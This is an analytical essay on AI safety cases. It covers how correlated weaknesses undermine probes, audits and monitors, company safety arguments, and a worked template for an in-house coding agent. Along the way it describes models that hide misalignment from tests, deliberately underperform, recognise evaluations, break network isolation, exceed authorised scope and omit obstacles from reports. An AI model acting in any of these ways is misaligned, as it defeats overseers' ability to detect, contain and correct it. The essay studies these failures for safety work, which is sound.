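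Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai find that these share almost all of their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A developer that used all three would have much less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would provide.

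Representation engineering, which includes finding and steering directions in a model's activations, has different weaknesses. It doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's answers, and it may help against emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. But a model that learned to deceive early enough might be able to trick representation engineering. AI debate, where two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, is less vulnerable to such deception but could fail if the models colluded. Dung and Mai therefore suggest combining the two methods, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model. The combination would still leave one gap, because training could make a model behave well in familiar situations but dangerously in new ones.

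They also argue that research should often favour methods with unusual weaknesses over methods that fail less often but in the same conditions as the others. Probe B is preferable to probe A for the same reason.

Their analysis, which they call exploratory, is based on argument rather than measurement. It covers methods for making models safe but not safety evaluations, so it doesn't show how much an audit and a probe overlap. Counting shared weaknesses also isn't enough to calculate a covariance, because two methods might share five weaknesses that hardly ever matter, or only one that accounts for most of the risk. A developer would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each method fails in it.

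Published miss rates can give a rough estimate of how often real detectors miss the same attack. Google DeepMind reported miss rates for its chosen probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of cyberattack request. If the four kinds were equally common, and misses were independent within each kind, both detectors would miss about 3.3% of attacks. That is higher than the roughly 2.4% found by multiplying their average miss rates, because both did worst on attacks disguised as stories.

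The overlap is modest, but the estimate leaves out any correlation within a kind of attack. Measuring that correlation would require counting the individual requests that both detectors missed. These detectors also looked for harmful user requests, and detectors of deceptive models could overlap much more in what they miss, since a model that is good at hiding from one may be good at hiding from others.

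### Evidence and protection

For catastrophes caused by misalignment, the risk is

P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

Evidence about the model reduces the estimate of the first factor, and protection such as a sandbox reduces the second. Anthropic allows for both in its safety case sketches, and would ideally end a case with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A case that uses both kinds of method has to multiply the two factors, which is easy to get wrong.

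The second factor has to be calculated for the misaligned models that passed the tests, not for all misaligned models. Suppose every misaligned model would eventually attempt something catastrophic, and the safeguards fail to stop 1% of ordinary misaligned models and 50% of concealing ones. Averaged over all misaligned models, the safeguards fail 5.9% of the time. But 89% of the misaligned models that pass the audit and probe A are concealing, and the safeguards fail about 45% of the time for the models that pass. With probe B, only 20% of the misaligned models that pass are concealing, and the safeguards fail about 11% of the time.

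| | With probe A | With probe B |
|---|---|---|
| P(misaligned), after passing both tests | 1.0% | 0.28% |
| P(catastrophe), if misaligned and passed both | 45% | 11% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.44% | 0.03% |
| Risk if the safeguards' average failure rate is used by mistake | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Using the average failure rate would understate the risk with probe A by a factor of more than seven. The tests and the safeguards both do badly against concealing models, and the covariance between them matters as much as the covariance between two tests.

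Using probe A again as a live alarm would probably do little to reduce the 45% if the probe misses a model because of how that model represents its plans. It would probably keep missing that model after release, just as a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time. Littlewood contrasts such programs with a pump, which may fail one day and start the next.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice of probe can decide whether a case succeeds. Clymer and colleagues used an illustrative ceiling of 0.1% for the risk of catastrophe over the whole deployment. With probe A, the risk would be more than four times this ceiling, although the mistaken calculation would put it safely below. With probe B and the same safeguards, the risk would be a third of the ceiling.

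## What developers' published safety arguments rest on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published safety arguments about their models, or guidelines for making such arguments. None of these documents is a complete safety case, but they show what evidence each company depends on. A withdrawal test makes this clearer by removing one method's evidence from an argument and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The companies rarely attach probabilities to their evidence, so applying the test to published arguments requires judgement.

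### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to writing an "affirmative case" once its models became capable enough. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies on LessWrong, the case had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a trial run, its pilot sabotage risk report, in October 2025, before it was obliged to. The report covered the models in use that summer, mainly Claude Opus 4.

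Anthropic's top claim was that the risk of the models' own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not completely negligible. It supported this with two general claims. It was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent and coherent dangerous goals, and that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic didn't think these claims were enough alone, so it also examined specific ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research.

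This argument would probably hold without interpretability, because it also relied on Opus 4's limited capabilities. The same evidence can matter much more for a stronger model. Suppose, for example, that interpretability lowers the probability that a model has dangerous goals from 4% to 2%, and that the acceptable risk is 0.1%.

| Chance that a model with dangerous goals succeeds | Risk with interpretability | Risk without it |
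|---|---|---|
| 1% (weaker model) | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 4% (stronger model) | 0.08% | 0.16% |

Interpretability halves the risk for both models, but only the weaker model's safety case passes the withdrawal test. A developer can therefore come to depend on a method without changing how it uses it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but had doubts about some of the reasoning and evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed, but was concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates misalignment risk as "low".

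If Anthropic uses "very low" and "low" consistently, it thinks the risk has gone up. But an outsider can't tell whether "low" means twice as much risk or a hundred times as much, or how close it is to the level at which Anthropic would hold a model back.

Interpretability probably matters more to the later ratings than it did to the pilot, because it is harder to argue that stronger models are unable to cause serious harm, and because they recognise tests more often. The steering experiments in Anthropic's system cards are among its few ways of checking whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Without them, Anthropic's argument would rely more on safeguards and on what it sees in real use.

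### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would have to support the claim that the run can safely continue. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines don't cover internal or external use of the finished model, so a developer would need a further argument for that.

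The guidelines cover three main kinds of technical safeguard:

- To make the model better aligned, developers should use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training data, and adjust graders so that they penalise cheating.
- To contain the model, they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and the systems around them, using saved versions of models from frontier training runs.
- To monitor it, they should run a live system that catches as many misaligned actions as possible and can pause a run automatically.

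Developers would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. This matters for a safety case because an investigator needs to know that neither a misaligned agent nor an employee hiding a mistake has edited them.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects. Otherwise, a misaligned grader could reward the same flaw in a new model and then give that model good marks on its safety tests, making the training record and the test results misleading for the same reason.

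The guidelines also call for several senior leaders to review the safety case, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the run. IT之家 adds that the leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. In his summary of the guidelines, thezvi also lists "pre-mortems", in which people record dissent by imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that the decision isn't concentrated at one level of management.

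thezvi thinks that following all of these guidelines would be a large improvement on current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that OpenAI relies on listing risks, which is a problem if the list is incomplete. He would also count an event as a misalignment incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something, even if a safeguard stops it.

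A blocked attempt causes no harm, but it is still evidence about the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned, and 30% of misaligned models would make a certain kind of attempt during training, compared with 1% of aligned models. Observing a single attempt would raise the chance of misalignment to about 23%. A developer that recorded only successful attempts would miss this evidence, and would miss more of it with a better sandbox.

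None of the safeguards in thezvi's summary is an interpretability method, so a safety case built from them would trivially pass the withdrawal test. The developer would have to rely on containing the model and on monitoring and testing what it does and writes.

### Four layers and three stages

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described three safeguards that reinforce each other: monitoring, alignment and security. By November, it had organised its protections into four layers:

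- Alignment makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful.
- Sandboxing limits what it can reach.
- Blocking safeguards stop particular actions before they take effect.
- Monitoring detects misbehaviour so that people or automated systems can intervene.

A model moves through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. Before each move, a safety review examines the claim that the four layers together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to at that stage. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

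During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. These restrictions can't continue once a model starts doing useful work. Staff may give it access to their Slack messages, code, internal systems and much more of the internet, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

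This shift greatly increases the alignment evidence that a safety case needs. Suppose a developer will accept a 0.1% chance per task that a model gets past its sandbox and does something harmful. If the sandbox fails to stop 1% of attempts, the model could make an attempt in up to 10% of tasks. Without the sandbox, the limit would be 0.1% of tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 clean test runs would be enough to support the 10% limit, but the 0.1% limit would take 3,000. Blocking safeguards and monitoring would reduce the 3,000, but only if they stop the kinds of attempt that the tests miss.

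OpenAI's experience shows why it wants several layers. In September 2026, a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and that it has since built a system that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

Some of the layers could still fail together, because OpenAI uses AI models to build and test them. In August, it predicted that models would soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. It already uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its research environments. If those models were misaligned, they might not report every weakness they found, and their failure to escape would be weak evidence that the environments are secure.

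OpenAI's safety argument relies little on interpretability. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that activation probes do the first screening for some of OpenAI's monitoring, but that frontier training runs and internal coding traffic go straight to an AI reviewer. All three approaches in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* are behavioural. Removing interpretability would therefore hardly change OpenAI's argument for the settings where its models are most dangerous.

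Removing the written chain of thought would do much more damage, because evidence for both the alignment and monitoring layers depends partly on it. OpenAI's monitors read it, and OpenAI's researchers use it to judge whether a model knew it was being tested or meant to deceive. The four layers are therefore not fully independent reasons for confidence, since a model that stopped writing down its intentions would weaken two of them. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was already harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

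### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest example of a developer basing a release decision on evidence is OpenAI's choice in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and worse at "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within what the user has approved. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the model would sometimes use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

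This behavioural evidence was enough for OpenAI to decide that customers shouldn't have the model. OpenAI didn't need to know why the model was less honest or what its activations looked like. It also didn't need an exact failure rate, because the tests only had to show that the new model was worse than the old one.

A developer needs much less evidence to reject a model than to approve one. If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored well, OpenAI would have had to ask whether the model recognised the tests and whether its honesty carried over to real work. Bad scores can also mislead, since OpenAI's models ignored warnings more often in tests than in similar real situations. But wrongly approving a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, which is worse than the time and money a developer loses by rejecting a sound one.

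OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding back a model to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, since an agent that misreports its work is both unsafe and a bad product. The decision is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a model had a flaw that customers would never notice. Interpretability would be most useful for a flaw like that, because ordinary tests might also miss it.

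OpenAI hopes to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model. Since passing after retraining is weaker evidence than passing on the first attempt, OpenAI's safety case for the next model should explain what it thinks went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and how it responded.

OpenAI also hasn't published a threshold for rejecting a model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports, which is also a form of dishonesty towards users. The problem may have been much smaller than in GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell how much worse a model would have to be for OpenAI to hold it back.

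### Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini couldn't scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a more formal argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't able to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. This is an inability argument, so DeepMind didn't have to show that the model's goals were good.

The argument relies on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's ability to reason about itself and its circumstances, such as how its developers train and monitor it. DeepMind argued as follows:

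1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of possible threats. For the second, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It made the tests public, so other people can run them on other models.

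The second step has a useful structure, because DeepMind could be wrong about one ability and still be right about the conclusion. Let *d*₁ be the probability that the model has the necessary stealth despite its test results, let *d*₂ be the same for situational awareness, and let *t* be the probability that the first step is wrong. If the doubts are independent, and the conclusion is treated cautiously as false whenever the first step is, the total doubt is at most

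*t* + (1 − *t*)*d*₁*d*₂

The two abilities give the argument two lines of support, but both depend on the first step, the claim that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm. If that claim is certain and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 10%, the doubt is only 1%. If there is a 20% chance that the claim is wrong, the doubt is 20.8%, and better tests could never bring it below 20%.

The argument contains no interpretability evidence, though such evidence could have strengthened the second step. A model would need some situational awareness to know that deliberately failing the tests was useful, so the tests are least reliable for the kind of model they are meant to detect. Developers could use steering experiments or probes to look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

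### The outside review

In April 2026, outside experts published a detailed review of DeepMind's argument (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). A team of six worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what it meant by the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

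The reviewers first read the paper separately and noted their concerns. They then worked through its scope and logic together. Two people each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's work. The team also came up with its own ways the model could cause harm, searched for evidence against DeepMind's claims, and wrote three counter-cases in the claims, arguments, evidence format. A counter-case argues against the developer's conclusion, so the developer has to answer a rival argument as well as individual complaints.

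Several of the problems the reviewers found concern the safety case's scope and purpose. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other software around it. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Test results that are good enough for a few research teams might fall far short of what a company-wide deployment needs. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

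The most important criticism was of the first step. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from seriously sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same level of stealth. Barrett and colleagues found that it supported this with a short analogy, not with case studies or a formal analysis of threats. They gave two counterexamples:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
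- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

Nobody in these incidents needed any stealth. A single bad change got through ordinary checks in a system where mistakes were very expensive.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, whose losses fell well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents. Companies make huge numbers of changes, so one very harmful mistake doesn't show that someone could cause one on purpose without being noticed. A saboteur would have to find a change that was both harmful enough and likely to pass review. But the examples show that such changes exist, and a saboteur who found one might only need to make it look like an honest error. That could take much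 less stealth than the most skilled humans have, which is the level DeepMind's argument requires.

The reviewers also argued that a model might cause severe harm without scheming, simply by being unreliable. DeepMind's claim does not cover this, but a reader who knew only that the model was "safe" might think DeepMind had ruled it out. The reviewers also worried about gradual harm, which a safety case that considers one model at a time would miss. If staff come to rely on AI too much, or a misaligned model weakens the company's safeguards, a later model could take advantage of the damage.

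### Eleven tests that amounted to three

Barrett and colleagues found that the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct ones. If several tests require much the same skill, a model that fails one will probably fail the others, so the extra failures provide little new evidence.

Tests don't have to be very similar for this to happen. If *k* tests each have a correlation of *ρ* with every other test, a standard formula for the number of independent tests that would be as informative is

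*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For eleven tests, a correlation of only 0.27 reduces this to about three.

Counting overlapping tests as independent can make a developer far too confident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous situational awareness, and that a model with this ability would still fail each independent test half the time, perhaps because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. A model without the ability always fails. After eleven independent failures, the chance that the model has the ability would be about 0.05%. If the eleven tests provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the chance would be 11%, about 200 times higher.

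Two of the reviewers tried to measure the strength of the evidence more formally, by estimating how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found that this made them look at the evidence from new angles, but that their estimates weren't directly useful. This is a reason for caution about calculating a final probability from a real safety case, and the calculation may be most useful for exposing weak assumptions.

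They also had doubts about the first step's claim that a model needs "basic" situational awareness. The research DeepMind cited supported the idea that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but it did not support "basic" as the right threshold.

Even if DeepMind was right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, its argument would soon be out of date. As with the coding agent, some of the abilities that would make the model dangerous also make it more useful, so DeepMind is working to create them. Barrett and colleagues say that the case should have explained what behaviour would make it invalid. In its model card, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the warning level on its tests, other models developed before the next scheduled tests will too.

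The review is good evidence that outsiders couldn't rely on the published argument, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. DeepMind may have some of the missing material, such as an analysis of possible hazards, but not have published it. The reviewers also praised the company for stating its argument and some of its weaknesses more openly than most developers do, which let them criticise it in detail.

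### What outsiders can check

The three companies have opened different parts of their arguments to outsiders:

| Developer | Who has looked from outside | What they can examine | An important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The risk reports, with more contact with the developer than DeepMind's reviewers had | The ratings have no numerical limit to compare them with |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Nobody checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments |
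| Google DeepMind | Barrett and colleagues | The published argument and its tests | The reviewers had no internal safety documents and couldn't tell whether the case affected a decision |

DeepMind's tests are the easiest to reproduce, because anyone with access to a model can run them on it. But repeating the tests doesn't help much if the weakest part of the argument is the claim that they measure the right abilities. METR assessed Anthropic's overall conclusion, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know, but members of the public have to trust METR's judgement about anything they can't see.

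In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors, including Apollo for its work on subversion. According to thezvi, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and see some of OpenAI's safety case documents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training.

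These projects could provide evidence missing from OpenAI's published argument. METR may be able to estimate how much the company's monitors miss, and Goodfire's work could add interpretability to a case that currently makes little use of it. However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire may publish what it learns as the project goes on, but outsiders might never find out whether its methods changed a decision.

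The terms of the agreements also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the riskiest models may be among them.

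Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees, matching a pledge by Anthropic. thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that, since the projects are short, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. He quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who all think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are in dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can check their main complaint by comparing the published terms with Altman's promise.

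## A template for a combined safety case, with a worked example

The safety arguments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to compare, because each company leaves out something different. A shared template would make the gaps easier to see. The one below is new and nobody has tried it on a real model, although most of its parts come from earlier work. It has four branches:

- what the model cannot do
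- evidence that it behaves as intended
- limits on the harm if it does not
- conditions that reopen the case

The first three correspond to the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments of Clymer and colleagues. The template leaves out their other type of argument, deference to an AI adviser, because a developer would first need a safety case for the adviser.

The rest of the design responds to gaps that Lee and colleagues found when they reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and structured safety arguments. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than an older one without saying whether anyone had shown the older one to be safe. Many didn't say whether their pieces of evidence were independent, and at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release. The template therefore has a column for pass marks, a column for shared weaknesses and a branch for reopening the case.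 Interpretability was also rare, with only six studies clearly using evidence about a system's internal mechanisms, compared with about 40 that clearly used behavioural evidence.

### Starting with hazards

Feakins and colleagues think that people who write safety cases for frontier AI have taken the term from safety engineering but not enough of its methods. Supporters of AI safety cases point to the long use of safety cases in other industries, but that history doesn't justify the AI versions if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

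Their main complaint is that writers on AI tend to start with a nearly finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. A safety engineer first defines the system and its setting, lists what could go wrong, and estimates and reduces each risk. The safety case then explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

This criticism is fair about hazards but partly out of date about timing, since OpenAI's 2026 guidelines would require a safety case during training. But engineers from other industries can't simply supply the list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues accept that it is unclear which hazards a frontier developer should include, and developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training. Developers therefore have to be able to add to the list after release.

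Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a coding agent, the hazard might be a hidden aim, and the hazardous event a planted flaw that reaches customers. They ask whether a known problem, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Under their definitions, a planted flaw is a hazardous event however little damage it does, because the amount of damage affects only the risk.

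A developer should eliminate each hazard if it can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. Some risk always remains, and a named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept it. British regulators ask for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so the owner can stop once further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose a flaw would cost $10 million and a new safeguard would lower its probability from 0.03% to 0.02%. The expected saving is $1,000, so the owner could reasonably reject the safeguard if it cost $1 million, but not if it cost $500.

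This reasoning is much harder to apply if the possible harm is human extinction, because almost no cost would be clearly too high. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem, but they don't explain how to judge whether a cost is proportionate when the harm seems infinite. The reasoning is easier to apply to a company's coding agent.

### A coding agent inside a company

Suppose that a software company has trained its own coding agent and wants 300 of its engineers to use it. The scope of the safety case is as follows:

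- The system is one version of the agent, with a fixed set of instructions, tools and permissions.
- The agent may edit the code of most of the company's products. It has no access to live systems, to the code that handles payments, or to the tests used in its own safety case.
- The decision is whether to allow this use for three months. The risk owner is the head of security, who doesn't answer for how fast the engineers work.
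- Unacceptable harm is a loss of more than $10 million caused by code the agent wrote, even if the loss comes years later.
- The probability of misalignment must be at most 1%, and the probability of unacceptable harm from deliberate flaws at most 0.1%.

Parts of this scope come from a more detailed example, the safety case that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. It concerns RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and which wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The safety case's top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

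RobotCorp divides this allowance between causes, with 1 in 20,000 for human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming by the agent. Every scenario has to go under exactly one cause so that the allowances can be added up. For example, a scenario where an attacker exploits a misaligned agent goes under whichever cause is dominant. Cases like this are easy to leave out. Barrett and colleagues noted in their review of DeepMind's argument that the company's risk categories didn't cover combinations of misuse and misalignment.

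A hazard log keeps track of what the company has done about each hazardous event. The coding agent's log might begin like this:

| Hazardous event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent plants a flaw deliberately | This safety case |
| The agent introduces a flaw by mistake | A separate case, based on ordinary software testing |
| A person uses the agent to plant a flaw | A separate case on misuse |
| The agent interferes with other company systems | Remove most of its access, and cover the rest in this case |
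| The agent affects the evidence about its own safety | Bar it from writing or grading the tests, and cover the rest in this case |

The last row is unusual in engineering because most engineered systems don't help write their own inspection reports. The RobotCorp team doesn't count anything the agent writes as evidence unless someone establishes it independently.

The company in this example trained the agent, so it has the agent's activations and training records, which a customer usually lacks. The RobotCorp team considered reusing DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that argument relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also concerned "severe harm", which DeepMind's reviewers took to start at $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component,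 including the conditions it depends on and the known ways the model can fail. Without one, a customer would have to leave much of the second branch blank and rely on the third. RobotCorp does this by assuming that its agent is misaligned.

### The filled-in template

Each row below is a node, meaning one claim and what goes with it. All the pass marks are invented.

| Node | Claim | Evidence | Pass mark | Strongest defeater | Shares a weakness with |
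|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inability | The agent can't break into well-defended systems alone | Safe stand-in tasks, after fine-tuning to draw out hidden ability | No success in 60 tasks | It underperforms on purpose | 2.1, 2.3, 3.1 |
| 2.1 Work sample | It plants noticeable flaws in under 0.15% of tasks | Reviews of 2,000 tasks drawn from real work | No planted flaws | It recognises tests | 1.1, 2.3, 3.2, 3.3, 4.1, 4.2 |
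| 2.2 Steering check | Its record in 2.1 doesn't depend on recognising tests | The same tasks with the test direction suppressed, and with random steering | Mentions of tests fall by 90%, with no more flaws than under random steering | It recognises tests in a way the direction misses | 2.4 |
| 2.3 Audit | It has no hidden aim that a good auditor would find | An open-ended audit by people and AI agents | No confirmed hidden aim, and at most 18% of model organisms missed | Real hidden aims are harder to find than planted ones | 1.1, 2.1, 2.4 |
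| 2.4 Probe B | Its activations show no sign of deception | Probe scores during the audit and the work sample | No score above a preset threshold, and at most 18.5% of model organisms missed | Real deception looks different from the organisms' deception | 2.2, 2.3, 2.5 |
| 2.5 Training record | Training didn't reward deception or use the probe | Records of what every grader received, and rewards for honest and deceptive answers | Complete records, and no kind of deception that earns more than honesty | The hidden aim began in pretraining | 2.4 |
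| 3.1 Restricted access | It can reach only what its tasks require | A red team's attempts to get round the restrictions | No unrepaired breach | It is more capable than the red team | 1.1 |
| 3.2 Review and monitoring | Safeguards stop most planted flaws | Flaws that engineers plant on purpose | 99% of ordinary flaws and 50% of well-hidden ones stopped | It hides flaws better than the engineers do | 2.1, 3.3, 4.2 |
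| 3.3 Recovery | The company can withdraw the agent's code | Timed drills | All affected code found within a day | Nobody notices the flaw until it has done damage | 2.1, 3.2, 4.2 |
| 4.1 Changes | The agent and its work are still those the company tested | Automatic records of versions, permissions and types of task | No unapproved change | New kinds of work look like old ones in the records | 2.1 |
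| 4.2 Surprises | The company would notice evidence against the case | Reports of incidents, alarms and blocked attempts | All reports reach the risk owner within a day | The worst failures produce no reports | 2.1, 3.2, 3.3 |

The first branch has only one node because the company can claim little about what the agent is unable to do. AISI wrote that arguments from capability tests were sufficient while models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms. This agent can plant a subtle flaw in a program, so the company can argue inability only for harder attacks.

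Most of the evidence is in the second branch. The work sample and the audit are behavioural, the steering check and the probe are white-box, and the training record covers the agent's history. The steering check provides little evidence about the agent unless there is a work sample for it to check. The company has to start collecting evidence for node 2.5 before training begins, because it can't record what its graders saw after the fact. This is a practical reason to accept Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case should begin early in development.

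The last column comes from work on software reliability by Littlewood and others. The column shows that the work sample shares weaknesses with six other nodes, more than any other node does. A flaw too subtle for the reviewers to notice would affect four nodes (2.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4.2), because they all depend on somebody noticing it.

The fourth branch covers when the company must review the case. In the RobotCorp example, any change to the model, its supporting software or its permissions requires repeating the tests. Until the agent passes them, it can propose changes to the code but not add them. The same rule applies to the coding agent's case, which also reopens after any confirmed attempt to plant a flaw, even if a safeguard blocked it, and expires after three months.

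The company should fix every pass mark before it sees the results. If the agent fails probe B, the company might try a second version of the probe, then a third. If each version independently misses 18.5% of misaligned models, a misaligned agent has a 46% chance of passing at least one of the three.

### The withdrawal test

Suppose the work sample and the training record leave a 10% chance that the agent is misaligned. The agent then passes the audit and probe B, which have the miss rates used earlier. An aligned agent would pass each test 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the two passes lower the probability of misalignment to about 0.3%. If the company removes either the audit or the probe, the probability rises to about 2.1%.

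Two tests provide redundancy only if either would be enough on its own. That would be true here if the company could tolerate a 5% chance of misalignment. Its limit is 1%, so it needs both tests, and discrediting either one defeats the case.

To meet the 1% limit even without one of its methods, the company would need a third. Suppose it adds a detector that misses 10% of ordinary misaligned models and 30% of those that conceal their flaws. Any two of the three methods would then leave the probability below 0.5%. Probe A would be a poor choice for the third method because, without probe B, probe A and the audit would leave the probability at about 1.0%, with no room for error in the estimates.

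But the top claim is about harm, and the withdrawal test can give a different answer for that claim. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example, in which the safeguards fail to stop 1% of ordinary misaligned agents and 50% of concealing ones.

| Evidence or protection removed | Probability of misalignment | Probability of unacceptable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0.03% |
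| Audit | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| Probe B | 2.1% | 0.53% |
| Safeguards | 0.3% | 0.28% |
| Audit and probe B | 10% | 0.59% |

Removing the audit has the same effect on the probability of misalignment as removing the probe, but removing the probe leaves ten times as much risk as removing the audit. This is because the audit mostly catches ordinary misaligned agents, which the safeguards would usually stop anyway. If the risk limit is 0.1%, the company could do without the audit but not without probe B or the safeguards. It should therefore run the withdrawal test on the top claim as well as on the claims beneath it.

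The company should also try removing anything that several nodes depend on. It measured the miss rates of both the audit and probe B on model organisms. If a critic shows that those organisms are nothing like real misaligned agents, the company can't rely on either result, and the probability returns to its starting value of 10%, above even the 5% limit. Losing the training record would do less damage. If that raised the starting probability to 20%, the two passes would still bring it down to about 0.6%.

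Even with nothing removed, the risk is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. That is twelve times RobotCorp's allowance for scheming, so the same evidence would not be enough in that case. Barrett and colleagues list as an open weakness that they did not derive their overall target, and the 0.1% limit here is no better justified.

### When the methods disagree

The agent might pass one test and fail the other. The table uses the same assumptions as before, and treats false alarms as independent.

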